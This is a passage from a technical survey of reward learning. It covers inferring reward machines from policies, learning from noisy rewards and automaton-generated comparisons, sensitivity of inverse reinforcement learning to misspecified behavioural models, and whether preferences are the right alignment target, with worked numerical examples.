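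The agent may also have to explore to learn the transition function. Errors in the inferred costs come from errors in the estimated transitions and policy, and can be very large if an avoided action is only slightly better than the demonstrator's. Of the two exploration algorithms, BEAR explores where it can most reduce a bound on the total error, while PCSE considers only a set of plausible policies that includes the best one, so it spends less time on irrelevant states. Both have guarantees on the number of samples they need, and PCSE clearly outperformed the other strategies in Yue and colleagues' experiments.

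### Reward machines and temporal logic

None of these methods can learn the nurse's rule from a state that records only the nurse's location. The rule forbids entering the ward before washing hands, but the methods can't forbid the ward itself because the demonstrations include visits to it.

A reward machine supplies the missing memory. It has a finite set of internal states, called nodes to distinguish them from the states of the environment, and it reads a sequence of labels such as "washed hands" or "entered ward". For each node and label, one function gives the next node and another gives the reward. Here is a machine for the rule "serve whoever did not get the last item":

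| Current node | Item goes to A | Item goes to B |
|---|---|---|
| A had the last item | Reward 0, stay | Reward 1, move to "B had the last item" |
| B had the last item | Reward 1, move to "A had the last item" | Reward 0, stay |

A two-node machine has to start somewhere, so let it start as if B had the last item. It then reads ABBA as follows:

1. A gets an item. The reward is 1, and the machine moves to "A had the last item".
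2. B gets an item. The reward is 1, and the machine moves to "B had the last item".
3. B gets another item. The reward is 0, and the machine stays where it is.
4. A gets an item. The reward is 1, and the machine moves to "A had the last item".

The total is 3. The second and third steps have the same label but different rewards, which no Markov reward on the original state could produce. The node is a memory state like those in fairness schemes, so adding it to the state makes the reward Markov again.

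Temporal logic states such rules as formulas, using operators such as "always" ($\mathbf{G}$), "next" ($\mathbf{X}$) and "until". The rule for sharing items becomes

$$\mathbf{G}(A \rightarrow \mathbf{X}B) \;\wedge\; \mathbf{G}(B \rightarrow \mathbf{X}A),$$

with an exception for the last item of a finite sequence. In words, whenever one person gets an item, the other gets the next. The nurse's rule is "do not enter the ward until you have washed your hands". Standard software translates formulas like these into automata.

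A formula is either true or false of a whole sequence, so ABBA and AAAA both fail, whereas the machine scores them 3 and 1. People may want the true-or-false result for a safety rule, but the graded scores give a learning agent more guidance.

### Inferring a machine from a policy

*Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Optimal Policies* (Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay, 2025) presents a method for inferring a reward machine without seeing its rewards or nodes. The method takes as input the transition function, the labels, an upper bound on the number of nodes, and the probability that the decision maker takes each action after every sequence of labels up to some length. The decision maker follows the entropy-based model.

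If the decision maker acts differently in the same state after two histories, the histories must lead to different nodes. Under the item-sharing machine, with a weight of 1 on the entropy bonus, the next item goes to the other person 73 per cent of the time. B therefore gets the next item 73 per cent of the time after A, and 27 per cent of the time after B. No machine with one node can explain this. (Shehab and colleagues attach labels to states and not to steps, but the reasoning is the same.)

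The algorithm applies this test to every pair of histories:

1. List all pairs after which the decision maker's action probabilities differ in some state.
2. Starting with one node, search for a machine that sends the two histories in each pair to different nodes. A SAT solver, a program that looks for true-or-false values satisfying a set of logical conditions, does the search.
3. If no such machine exists, add a node and search again.
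4. Once a machine exists, find its rewards by ordinary inverse reinforcement learning on the enlarged state.

If the environment has $|\mathcal{S}|$ states and the machine has at most $u_{\max}$ nodes, histories of length $|\mathcal{S}|\,u_{\max}^2$ are long enough to reveal any conflict. Suppose we run the true machine and the inferred one side by side. Together with the state of the environment, they have at most $|\mathcal{S}|\,u_{\max}^2$ combined positions. A longer history must return to an earlier position, and we can cut out the loop without changing where the history ends. So any conflict that appears in a longer history also appears in a short one.

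In practice much shorter histories can be enough. For a patrol of four rooms, the bound is $16 \times 4^2 = 256$ steps, but histories of 6 steps identified the machine.

| Task | States | Length of histories | Pairs of histories to separate | Solver time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patrol four rooms | 16 | 6 | 7,264 | 0.81 |
| Patrol with a hallway between rooms | 9 | 9 | 241,435 | 2.86 |
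| Stack blocks in three arrangements, in order | 60 | 9 | 31,656 | 0.56 |
| Stack blocks in two arrangements, avoiding a third | 60 | 8 | 24,763 | 0.48 |

These figures assume that repeating a label never changes the machine's state, as in the item-sharing example. Without this assumption, the first task has 168,341 pairs.

In the first three tasks, the solver found only the true machine with its nodes renamed. In the last task, it found more than 1,000 different machines with four nodes. In that task, the robot earns 1 per step forever if it builds the two arrangements without passing through the bad one. If it passes through the bad one, it gets 0.2 once and then nothing. After either outcome, its actions make no difference to its reward, so it acts at random. Because its behavior is the same after success and failure, the smallest machine that fits has three nodes and merges the two outcomes.

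The method guarantees policy equivalence, which means that the inferred machine produces the same behaviour as the true one after every history in this environment. The two machines can still assign different values to outcomes. At the discount factor of 0.9 that Shehab and colleagues used, a reward of 1 at every step forever is worth 10. A machine that merges success and failure can represent this advantage of success only as a single reward when the task ends. If the agent later uses a discount factor of 0.99, the endless stream of rewards is worth 100, but the single reward stays the same. The agent could then give up a safe success for some other reward of 50.

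Access to exact action probabilities is also a strong assumption. In a finite record, two histories that lead to the same node will rarely show the same action frequencies, so an agent has to check that a difference is too large to be chance before it separates the histories.

### When the labels are unknown too

An agent learning from someone who patrols rooms may never have been told which squares belong to which room. In *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories*, Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2026) infer the labels and the reward machine together, using only the sequence of states and the policy. The same length of history is sufficient. In the patrol task, histories of 9 steps left 36 solutions, all identical to the true one except for the names of the nodes and labels.

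The difficulty is the number of pairs, which reached 414 million. The 2026 method therefore starts with short histories and keeps a sample of the machines that still fit. It then looks for pairs of longer histories that lead to the same node in some of these machines and to different nodes in the others, ideally with half of the machines in each group. The agent asks how the decision maker would act after each history in a pair. Different answers rule out the machines in which both histories lead to the same node, but matching answers rule out none, because different nodes can produce the same behaviour.

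| Method | Length of histories | Pairs stored | Memory for pairs (GB) | Total time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All histories | 9 | 414 million | 24.76 | 7,186 |
| Chosen queries | 13 | 0.29 million | 0.15 | 3,545 |

With up to 250 queries at each length and a sample of 200 machines, 29 of 30 trials found the correct set of solutions by length 13. Random queries still left an average of 378 candidates. In a warehouse task, a robot had to carry goods between two places and avoid a danger zone. Every trial with a sample of 100 machines succeeded by length 12, while random queries had not succeeded by length 20.

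Shehab and colleagues call this a foundational step. It needs a small number of discrete states and a decision maker that can report exact action probabilities after any history the agent names, which software can do but people can't.

### When the rewards are noisy

Sometimes the agent receives a reward at each step, for example a rating from a supervisor. Standard methods search for a machine that reproduces every reward exactly. No such machine exists if the same history earns 0.95 one day and 1.05 the next. If no history repeats, they can always find one by adding nodes to fit the noise.

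In *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines*, Corazza, Gavran and Neider (2025; shorter version 2022) let each transition of a reward machine draw its reward from a distribution. The method assumes a known bound $\epsilon_c$ on the noise, and a machine fits if every observed reward is within $\epsilon_c$ of the mean the machine predicts. When a new observation contradicts the current machine, the algorithm first tries to change the means. If that fails, it searches for the smallest machine that fits all the contradicting observations so far.

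Suppose a supervisor rates an item at about 1 if it goes to the person who missed out last time and at about 0 otherwise, with errors of up to 0.1. If the noise allowance $\epsilon_c$ is 0.1, a single node can't fit both ratings, so the agent finds two nodes. If the allowance is set too high, at 0.6, one node with a mean of 0.5 fits every rating, and the agent misses the dependence on history.

Corazza and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming that two reward distributions with different means never fit inside the same interval of width $2\epsilon_c$. The algorithm then converges to a machine with the correct mean reward after every sequence of labels. This result is stronger than policy equivalence because the agent observes rewards as well as behaviour.

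They tested the algorithm on a mining task and a farming task, with ten runs for each method. An earlier method for exact rewards ran out of time on both, because it kept building larger machines. A third method, which replayed each history several times and averaged the rewards, was slower in the mining task and got stuck in the farming task, where the same history rarely occurred twice. Without noise, all three methods did equally well.

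### Comparisons generated by an automaton

An automaton can also take the place of the human judge in reward learning from comparisons. In Alinejad, Velasquez and colleagues (2025), in *RLAF*, the automaton tracks which subgoals a trajectory $\xi$ has completed in the right order, and the trajectory gets the score

$$w_s \cdot (\text{subgoals completed}) - w_d \cdot (\text{distance to the next subgoal}),$$

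with $w_s$ much larger than $w_d$. With weights of 10 and 1, a robot that has completed two subgoals and stands three squares from the next scores 17. One that has completed a single subgoal and stands one square from the next scores 9. The agent uses only the ranking. It fits a reward on the enlarged state so that the better trajectory in each pair has a higher return by some margin, and then learns a policy from this reward. It can do this once, or keep generating new comparisons as its policy improves.

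This means no one has to choose a number for every transition. Alinejad and colleagues tested the method on six tasks, from small grids to a simulated warehouse robot with a 12-dimensional state. They report that it often outperformed hand-written reward machines and methods based on temporal logic.

But the method needs the automaton as input, so it passes on a known rule rather than discovering anyone's preferences. The score above also has no term for breaking a prohibition. A robot loses no points for crossing a forbidden area on its way to a subgoal, so a safety rule would need its own term.

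Alinejad and colleagues prove that the learned policy is nearly optimal, assuming the learned return is close to the true return for most trajectories. Comparisons alone cannot ensure that the two returns are close. For example, returns of 0, 1 and 10 rank three trajectories in the same order as returns of 0, 9 and 10, but an even chance of the best and worst trajectories has an average return of 5, which beats the middle trajectory only in the first case.

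### Machines that fit only the sample

A machine can reproduce every history in the data and still be wrong about longer ones. *Inferring Reward Machines and Transition Machines from Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Wu, Liu and Zhang, 2025) gives conditions that rule this out when the agent observes rewards and the environment is deterministic. The sample must reach every node, use every transition, and contain evidence that distinguishes any two histories leading to different nodes. The algorithm starts with a separate node for each history and merges nodes that are consistent with each other. If the sample meets the conditions, the result is the smallest correct machine.

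It is also fast. On a 4-by-4 grid it took 3.9 seconds, while two earlier methods took about 5,500 and more than 6,000 seconds. On a 5-by-5 grid it took 56 seconds, and the other two timed out.

The conditions refer to the true machine, so nobody can confirm them from the data alone, but the number of nodes in the learned machine can still indicate a problem. In a 25-by-25 grid where past events determined which squares the agent could enter, the full method found a reward machine with 2 nodes from either 1,000 or 10,000 recorded runs. Wu and colleagues then removed the part that remembers which squares are open. The reward machine had to account for those changes too, and it grew to 218 nodes with 1,000 runs and 15 with 10,000. A machine whose size depends this much on the amount of data is probably overfitted to the sample.

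A small machine can fit the data and still be wrong. Suppose the data show that B gets an item after A or AA, and that A gets one after B or BB. A two-node machine fits all of this data, but so does the rule "serve whoever has fewer items". The two first differ after AAB, when the machine gives the next item to A and the other rule gives it to B. Holding back the longest histories to test the machine will reveal the mistake only if they include a case like this.

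Checking every history is practical only for tiny machines. If the environment has one state and the machine has at most two nodes, it is enough to check histories of up to four items, and there are 30 of them. A tally that stops counting at a lead of two items needs five nodes. The sufficient length then rises to 25 items, and there are more than 33 million histories of that length alone. An interviewer therefore has to work out where the remaining candidates disagree and ask about those histories first.

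## Checking an inferred objective before an agent acts on it

An inferred objective can fit every recorded choice and still be wrong if the method makes a false assumption about how a decision maker's wants lead to their actions. Some false assumptions are harmless, so it helps to know which ones to worry about.

### Harmless errors and harmful ones

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, compare the inferred reward with the true one in two ways. The strict test is whether both rewards rank all policies alike. The lenient test is whether they have the same optimal policies. With unlimited data from one environment, the standard behavioural models offer these guarantees:

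| What the learning agent gets wrong | What it can still rely on |
|---|---|
| How consistent the decision maker is ($\beta$ in the Boltzmann model, or the weight on randomness in the entropy-based model) | The ranking of all policies |
| The pattern of mistakes under the Boltzmann model, if the best action is always the most common and every action sometimes occurs | The optimal policies, but not the ranking of the others |
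| Any mistakes at all, if the agent assumes perfect choices | Nothing |
| The discount factor or the transition function | Nothing, under any of the three models |

When rewards are additive, a wrong $\beta$ does no harm because it only rescales all the rewards, but a wrong consistency value can cause errors for some non-additive objectives. Take the policy maker with a power-mean exponent of 1/4 and a consistency of $\tau = 10$, who chooses (4, 4) over (9, 1) 80 per cent of the time. A learning agent that assumes $\tau = 5$ will infer an exponent of about 0.02 from the same answers. It could discover the error by asking about two outcomes that each have equal values, such as (5, 5) and (4, 4), because the exponent doesn't affect that choice. The policy maker will choose (5, 5) about 90 per cent of the time, whereas $\tau = 5$ predicts only 75 per cent.

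Errors in the discount are more troublesome. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) prove that a nearly correct discount does not guarantee a nearly correct reward, though they had at first supposed it would. They measure the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0, if they rank all policies in the same order, to 1, if they rank them in opposite orders. Unrelated rewards are about 0.5 apart. However small the error in the discount, the inferred reward may be 0.5 or more from the true one.

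For example, suppose someone can go straight to their destination for a reward of 1, or take a detour that earns 0 on the first step and 1 on the second. Their discount factor is 0.9, so the detour is worth 0.9, and they usually go straight. A learning agent that assumes a discount factor of 0.91 has to find rewards that also make the detour worth 0.9. Rewards of 91.9 and −100 do this, because $91.9 - 0.91 \times 100 = 0.9$. But with the true discount factor, these rewards make the detour worth $91.9 - 90 = 1.9$, more than the reward of 1 for going straight.

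The main weakness of the result as a guide to practice is that few people would believe in rewards of 91.9 and −100. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that their analysis covers the worst case and that ruling out some rewards in advance may help. In the example, if all rewards must be between −10 and 10, the detour can at best match the alternative. But Skalse and Abate also cite experiments by Chan and colleagues in which wrong behavioural models caused large errors in the inferred reward, and better models reduced them.

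The theorems also cover small errors in the observed policy. If someone picks one option 50.1 per cent of the time, an error of 0.2 percentage points in the data can reverse their apparent preference. Skalse and Abate's measure ignores scale, so it counts this as a complete reversal, even though a wrong choice here would make almost no difference.

These guarantees all require that the assumed model could produce the observed policy under some reward. They don't cover a decision maker who gives the second item to whoever missed the first, because no Markov reward on the original states produces that policy.

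People may not have a single discount factor at all. Psychologists often describe them as discounting hyperbolically, so that a reward $t$ steps away counts for $1/(1+kt)$ of its value. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, give the example of a gym membership with $k = 1$. Joining has a reward of −1, exercising −16, enjoying the benefits 30 and going home 0. In advance, the whole plan is worth

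$$-1 - \tfrac{16}{2} + \tfrac{30}{3} = 1,$$

so the person joins. Once they have joined, exercising is worth $-16 + 30/2 = -1$, so they go home.

If the learning agent assumes exponential discounting and perfect choices, and knows that going home is worth 0, it must conclude that this person doesn't mind paying for a membership they never use. An agent acting on that reward might renew it. Assuming hyperbolic discounting instead doesn't fully solve the problem. Skalse and Abate show that the behaviour of people who discount hyperbolically generally isn't enough to identify the right policy. It is also unclear which policy is right in this case, since the person wanted to exercise when they joined and wants to go home now.

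### A goal or a mistake?

The gym member shows why a learning agent needs to separate what someone wants from how well they pursue it. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that an agent cannot do this from behaviour alone. They describe a person by a reward $R$ and a planner $p$, a function that turns any reward into a policy. The planner contains all the person's skill, habits and biases. The learning agent observes only the resulting policy $\pi = p(R)$.

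Any reward whatever can explain any policy, because there is always a planner that ignores the reward and produces $\pi$. For someone who gives the second item to whoever missed the first, all of these explanations fit:

| What they want | How they choose |
|---|---|
| Equal shares | Well |
| Both items for the same person | By always picking the worse option |
| Nothing | By a fixed habit of alternating |
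| To perform exactly these actions | By taking the largest immediate reward |

Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the learning agent already knows what the person would do in every situation, so more observations can't help. Including the history in the state doesn't help either. A wrong guess may also lead to a large loss. If the agent must choose once between A and B, and each choice could be worth anything from −1 to 1, the largest possible loss is 2. Tossing a coin still risks an expected loss of 1. They cite a general theorem that, whatever an agent does, some reward makes its expected loss at least half the largest possible one.

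Preferring the simplest explanation of someone's behavior doesn't settle what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward. Any explanation must reproduce the policy, so it can't be much shorter than the policy's own program. "They want nothing and do this by habit" needs only that program and a few extra characters, so it is among the shortest explanations. It can also contain the sensible explanation as a subroutine, use it to compute the policy, and then set the reward to zero. Reversing the signs in both the planner and the reward adds just as little length, so simplicity can't distinguish someone who wants equal shares from someone who hates them and always chooses badly.

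Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the sensible explanation is longer, because it must account for how strong each bias is, for example why irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. They call this claim a conjecture. But the rest of their argument is enough to show a problem without it, since a tie between equal shares and their opposite is already useless to an agent.

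They conclude that inference needs normative assumptions about what counts as a reasonable goal or a reasonable way of choosing, which observation can't supply. People make such assumptions about each other all the time and often agree. A fairly weak assumption would exclude most of the table, namely that when the options are simple and the results are easy to see, people don't reliably choose what they like least. It is difficult to choose assumptions that are strong enough to be useful but don't classify real goals as errors.

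### Inferring the bias along with the preference

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) explicitly assumes that people may have false beliefs, choose somewhat randomly and discount hyperbolically. A naive person, like the gym member, doesn't foresee that they will change their mind, while a sophisticated one does and plans around it.

In the main example, people walk across a small town to eat. A naive person who prefers the vegetarian café takes the shortest route, passes a doughnut shop and gives in. A sophisticated person with the same tastes takes a longer route that avoids the shop. The learning agent starts with a range of possible utilities, beliefs, discount rates and noise levels, then uses Bayes' rule to calculate the probability of each combination given the observed route.

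Allowing for inconsistent discounting can reverse the inferred preference. In one test, a person ate doughnuts twice and went to the café once, by the route that avoids temptation. A model without inconsistent discounting inferred that the person preferred doughnuts. Evans and colleagues' model, which included it, gave a 59 per cent probability that the person preferred the café, and 54 per cent of 50 human participants thought so too.

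The match with human judgement is weaker than it looks. The reported margin of error is 7 percentage points, so the participants may have been evenly split. The result does show that many people don't simply count visits, but not that they are right, and Evans and colleagues themselves want a better standard than other people's guesses.

Another of their experiments matters more for non-additive goals. Participants saw someone go to the café twice and then end up at the doughnut shop the third time. They rated temptation as the best explanation, but another candidate was that the person wanted variety, a goal that depends on history. Evans and colleagues' model gives each meal a fixed utility, so it cannot represent this goal and must attribute the third visit to temptation, false belief or noise.

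### Observations that separate them

Temptation and variety predict the same third meal but respond differently to changes in the situation.

| Change | If they were tempted | If they want variety |
|---|---|---|
| They must order all three meals a week ahead | Café every time | Café twice, then doughnuts |
| Someone else gave them doughnuts on the first two days | Doughnuts again if they pass the shop | Café |
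| They can pay a little to have the doughnut shop closed on the third day | May pay | Won't pay |

The same approach works for sharing. Suppose the decision maker gives the first item to B and the second to A, and a learning agent has to determine whether the motive is fairness or habit. The interviewer can tell the decision maker that A's item broke before A could use it. Someone who wants equal shares will give the next item to A, while someone who just alternates will give it to B. If the decision maker seems to have miscounted, showing them the totals will reveal whether they were acting on a false belief.

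Three kinds of evidence favour a non-additive goal over a bias: the choices change with the facts the goal is about, the pattern survives a delay between choosing and receiving, and the decision maker still endorses the goal after seeing what it leads to. This evidence is not proof, because a planner that always does the opposite of what the person wants could produce all the same answers. The interviewer also has to assume that people understand the questions and believe what they hear. Treating the order placed a week ahead as the real preference is a normative assumption too, since someone could argue that people plan too ambitiously and choose more honestly when they are hungry.

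### Demonstrators with a known margin of error

If nobody can describe the kinds of mistakes people make, it may be easier to say how large the mistakes are. Kim and colleagues' 2026 work on imperfect demonstrators requires only a limit on how much expected reward each demonstrator might lose. The method keeps every reward function that respects all the limits, so adding a demonstrator can shrink the set but never enlarge it.

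They prove that the demonstrations don't have to include an optimal one. Suppose the best policy gives every item to A, and a demonstrator gives A 90 per cent of them, with a declared limit of 0.05. The two sets of shares differ by $0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2$. Under every remaining reward, the best policy then loses at most $0.2 + 0.05 = 0.25$, when the rewards for A and B add up to 1. The actual maximum loss in this example is about 0.06. Another theorem applies even if no demonstrator comes close to the best policy, provided that each badly wrong reward is ruled out by at least one demonstrator's limit. They also construct data on which an entropy-based method and a ranking method keep making an error of fixed size, even as the guaranteed error of their own method approaches zero. Experiments in grid worlds and in fine-tuning language models agreed with the theory.

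The method assumes that the declared limits are true and that the reward is additive. If the reward is not additive, the set of candidate rewards will not become empty and reveal the error, because a constant reward respects every limit. Suppose one careful demonstrator gives everything to A because B already has plenty, and another gives everything to B because A already has plenty. If the state doesn't record who already has plenty and both limits are zero, the only rewards left are those that value both choices equally. It is therefore a warning sign if the set shrinks towards constant rewards as careful demonstrators are added. Either they are indifferent, which is easy to check by asking them, or the state leaves out something they care about.

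### A checking procedure

Skalse and Abate recommend examining inferred rewards closely and combining behaviour with other kinds of data. For a non-additive objective, the examination could go like this:

1. Hold out reordered histories. If the test set is a random sample, most of its histories will resemble ones used for fitting, and a model can do well without having learned what matters about the past. Hold back whole patterns, such as every history in which someone gets two items in a row.
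2. Compare the errors with the decision maker's own consistency. Someone who repeats their answer 90 per cent of the time leaves little room for improvement on a model that is right 88 per cent of the time, but plenty on one that is right 70 per cent of the time.
3. Change the environment. For an additive reward, a different starting state is a weak test, because two rewards that rank policies alike from one starting point still do so from another. Changing what the actions lead to, or how long the process lasts, is much more revealing. For a non-additive objective, change what people already have as well.
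4. Collect every objective that fits about equally well, find the best policy for each, and score that policy on all the others. If every policy does well on every objective, the remaining ambiguity is harmless in this environment.
5. If some policy does badly, find a choice on which the objectives disagree and ask about it.

Here is how held-out histories can separate three kinds of memory. The table shows who should get the next item.

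| History | Whoever has fewer items | Whoever did not get the last item | Whoever has less after older items fade by 10 per cent a step |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAB | B | A | B |
| AABB | Either | A | A |
| ABBA | Either | B | B |

AAB identifies the turn-taker, and AABB identifies the person who keeps a plain tally. ABBA is less useful than it looks because its faded totals, 1.73 and 1.71, are so close that someone who makes occasional mistakes would answer almost at random.

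### (5, 5) or (16, 1)?

Suppose that, after fitting, the learning agent knows that the decision maker uses a power mean with equal weights and that the exponent is between 0 and 1/2. The agent must choose whether to give A and B utilities of (5, 5) or (16, 1).

| Exponent | Score of (5, 5) | Score of (16, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 4 |
| 1/4 | 5 | 5.06 |
| 1/2 | 5 | 6.25 |

The ranking changes at an exponent of about 0.24, so (5, 5) ranks higher over nearly half the range and (16, 1) over the rest. An agent that uses the midpoint as its best estimate will pick (16, 1) by a margin of 0.06 and leave B with almost nothing, and its choice alone won't show how close the decision was.

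Averaging over the range doesn't help much. If every exponent is equally likely, (16, 1) has an average score of 5.08, again barely ahead of (5, 5). Guarding against the worst case doesn't help much either. Choosing (16, 1) when the exponent is 0 loses 1 point out of 5, and choosing (5, 5) when it is 1/2 loses 1.25 out of 6.25. (16, 1) is therefore the more cautious choice if one counts points, but the two tie if one counts percentages, since both losses are exactly 20 per cent.

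Asking the decision maker is much better. If their answers follow the earlier error model with $\tau = 10$, they pick (5, 5) about 90 per cent of the time if the exponent is 0 and about 10 per cent of the time if it is 1/2. One answer therefore shifts the odds between these two exponents by a factor of about 9, and two matching answers shift them by a factor of about 87. If they prefer (5, 5), the agent can next ask them to choose between (4.5, 4.5) and (16, 1), which divides the remaining range of exponents at about 0.12.

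Sometimes the agent does not need to ask. If (9, 4) is also available, it scores 6 at an exponent of 0 and 6.25 at 1/2, and it is at least as good as both other options everywhere in between. An agent that still considers the whole range of exponents will therefore take (9, 4) without asking anyone, whereas one that settled on exactly 1/2 would be indifferent between (9, 4) and (16, 1).

### When the agent acts

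An agent that has learned the right objective also needs the information to apply it. Suppose the agent must choose between (16, 1) and (1, 16) every week for ten weeks. Alternating gives A and B totals of (85, 85), while favouring A every week gives them (160, 10). Alternating scores 85, and favouring A scores 40 at an exponent of 0 and 62.5 at 1/2. Since alternating is better at both exponents, the agent doesn't need to know which one is right as long as it knows whose turn it is.

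If the agent's state contains no record of the past, not even the week number, the best it can do is toss a coin each week. Each person's expected total is then 85, but the gap between their totals will typically be about 47. The agent therefore needs the memory that made the objective fit when it acts. That memory must survive restarts, and copies of the agent that serve the same people must share it.

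An additive proxy would miss this problem because it gives the same top score, 170, whether the agent alternates or favours A for all ten weeks and gives B almost nothing. If A's good weeks were worth 16.1 instead of 16, favouring A would score higher than alternating. Anyone monitoring the agent should therefore track each person's total as well as the score the agent is maximising.

### Are preferences the right target?

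The checks so far rest on the assumption that an agent should act on the decision maker's preferences once it has inferred them. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) reject this assumption in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*. They argue that preferences fail to capture much of what people mean by their values, that people can't always weigh those values against each other as a utility function requires, and that a rational person need not maximise expected utility. They propose that AI systems instead follow normative standards that suit the systems' social roles and that the people affected agree on.

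The sharing problem partly supports their view. If a decision maker gives B's interests a low weight out of prejudice, a more accurate inference only makes the agent reproduce that prejudice more closely. A standard for the role of distributing supplies could forbid this, whatever the decision maker wants.

Defenders of reward learning reply that much of the criticism applies to a single additive reward, and that the alternatives can already express limits, fairness and dependence on the past. An agent that keeps several objectives open can also leave a hard comparison unsettled instead of inventing an exchange rate between them. Defenders also argue that standards need interpreting. "Distribute supplies impartially" doesn't determine whether (5, 5) is better than (16, 1), and a natural way to find out is to ask people which of two distributions meets the standard better. Reward-learning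 methods can learn from those answers. Defenders can add that the people negotiating a standard will have conflicting preferences about it, which will again need to be combined.

These are good reasons to keep the methods, but defenders who give them concede a good deal about what the methods infer. An agent that learns which distribution people judge to be proper is no longer learning what its user wants. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem means that defenders, too, need normative assumptions to infer values from behaviour, and someone has to choose and justify those assumptions.

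*Pluralistic Alignment Over Time* (Klassen, Alamdari and McIlraith, 2024) proposes temporal pluralism, in which an AI system reflects different people's values at different times. When people disagree about values, the agent may therefore not have to pick one objective or blend them all. Suppose A wants silence in a shared room and B wants loud music, and each would get 1 from their own choice, 0 from the other's and 0.3 from quiet music. Over two evenings, quiet music gives each of them a total of 0.6, while one evening of silence and one of loud music gives each a total of 1.

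Alternating between people's values turns a dispute about values into a problem of fairness over time, so the tools for stating and checking fairness goals of that kind apply. The agent needs a record of whose values it has served, and someone must decide how long a person can reasonably wait for a turn. Alternating works less well when one person's turn undoes another's, as when one wants to plant trees and the other wants to clear the land. It doesn't work for a decision made only once, such as where to build a town's only hospital.
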